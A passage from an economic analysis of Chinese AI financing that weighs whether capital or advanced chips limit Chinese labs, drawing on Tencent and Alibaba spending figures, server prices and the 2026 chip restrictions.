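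Of the AI companies with both government and private investors, 71% received government money first. The economists think private funds treat a government investment as a sign that a company is worth backing, particularly if the government fund is from the company's home region and the company has little software to show. Local funds also picked faster-growing companies than funds from elsewhere, perhaps because they knew the companies better. But some private investors might have invested anyway, and government funds may simply invest at an earlier stage.

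The summary concludes that it is unclear whether the results justify the cost. The evidence is weaker still for frontier labs, because the data end in 2023, before most of the labs' large funding rounds, and the number of programs is a poor measure of a company whose main product is one very expensive model. The study suggests that officials can find promising small companies in their own cities, but it doesn't show that they can choose well which lab should receive 10 billion yuan.

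### Are Chinese labs short of money or chips?

Wright told the New York Times that limits on finance "will be probably more decisive" than limits on chips in the long run, according to Stan. In *China's Financial and Fiscal Decay*, Wright (2026) argues that the country's financial and fiscal systems are becoming less effective at supporting domestic growth. One reason, according to Rhodium Group's earlier study *The Mountain is High, the Lead Investor is Far Away*, is that banks find it easier to renew loans to unproductive local companies than to write the loans off, which leaves less credit for newer industries.

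Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), at the same firm, put more weight on chips. Their *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* notes that Chinese developers repeatedly name computing power as a core constraint. It argues that China can match the scale of American computing only if it builds a complete chip industry of its own. Moody's considers access to advanced hardware China's biggest constraint, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*.

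For 2025, the evidence favours the chip explanation. Tencent's capex in the third quarter fell 24% from a year earlier to 13.0 billion yuan ($1.9 billion), although Tencent (2025) reported free cash flow of 58.5 billion yuan ($8.7 billion) that quarter. Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Third-Quarter Profit Jumps 19% on Gaming, Advertising, and AI Gains* reports that managers said the supply of chips had changed but their strategy had not. A comparison with Alibaba supports this account, though a company may prefer to blame its suppliers for low spending. Alibaba spent more than twice as much as Tencent that quarter despite having less spare cash. Rhodium notes that Alibaba could make some of its own chips and had better access to data centres abroad.

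The shortage probably limited Tencent's cloud sales more than its research. Its president, Martin Lau, said in remarks carried by NetEase's news site that the company kept scarce chips for its own use instead of renting them out, and that cloud revenue would otherwise have grown faster. Morningstar reported that Tencent had enough chips for its internal needs. An independent lab that rents its computing is worse off because it has to compete for whatever capacity the cloud companies are willing to rent out.

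Chip supplies improved in 2026 as the Chinese manufacturer SMIC delivered more chips and Nvidia's H200 became easier to buy. Tencent's capex in the third quarter was six times that of a year earlier, and its free cash flow turned negative. This would be expected if a shortage of chips, rather than cash, had limited Tencent's spending. It also shows how quickly spending can exceed the cash coming in once chips are available.

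The shortages of money and chips are hard to separate in practice, because scarce chips are expensive. *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* reports that sellers on a Chinese second-hand site were asking nearly $3 million (20 million yuan) for an Nvidia server, about eight times the American price. At that price, 10 billion yuan buys about 500 servers, compared with about 4,000 at the American price. Large companies surely pay less, but buying Chinese chips poses a similar problem, because more of them are needed. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that DeepSeek would need four of Huawei's 950 chips to match one Nvidia GB300. When he says that DeepSeek cannot afford to train the largest models, he may be describing a shortage of chips as much as a shortage of money.

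The size of China's economy complicates Wright's argument. Huxiu says that AI will account for only about 1.5–2% of all investment in China in 2027, so the country could finance much more of it if banks and officials chose to. ChinaTalk says that the supply of funding is "not the binding constraint" on Chinese AI companies, which need customers more. This disagreement is partly about words, since a lab with few paying customers will also struggle to find investors once share prices fall. But both sources weaken the idea that China lacks the money in any absolute sense, though it does lack investors who will risk very large sums on research that may fail.

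### What would happen if chip supply improved

If chips are the main limit, a better supply should let Chinese companies close part of the spending gap with the United States within a year or two. Platform companies would keep buying chips and have little difficulty raising the money, and independent labs would train larger models soon after cloud companies had spare computing capacity. Chip prices would also fall, so existing budgets would buy more.

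If Wright is correct, spending would rise at first and then slow while chips were still available. Companies would borrow more, sell more shares and eventually cut their plans. The independent labs would probably cut first, and more frontier research would move to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent.

The evidence from 2026 fits the first stage of both predictions. Spending doubled when chips became easier to buy, and companies turned to outside finance to pay for it, but a lack of money has not yet forced the largest ones to cut back. A stronger test would need several years of good chip supply, which China may not get. In November 2026 the American government moved to stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, and Tencent and Alibaba warned that the new restrictions would slow their growth in AI.
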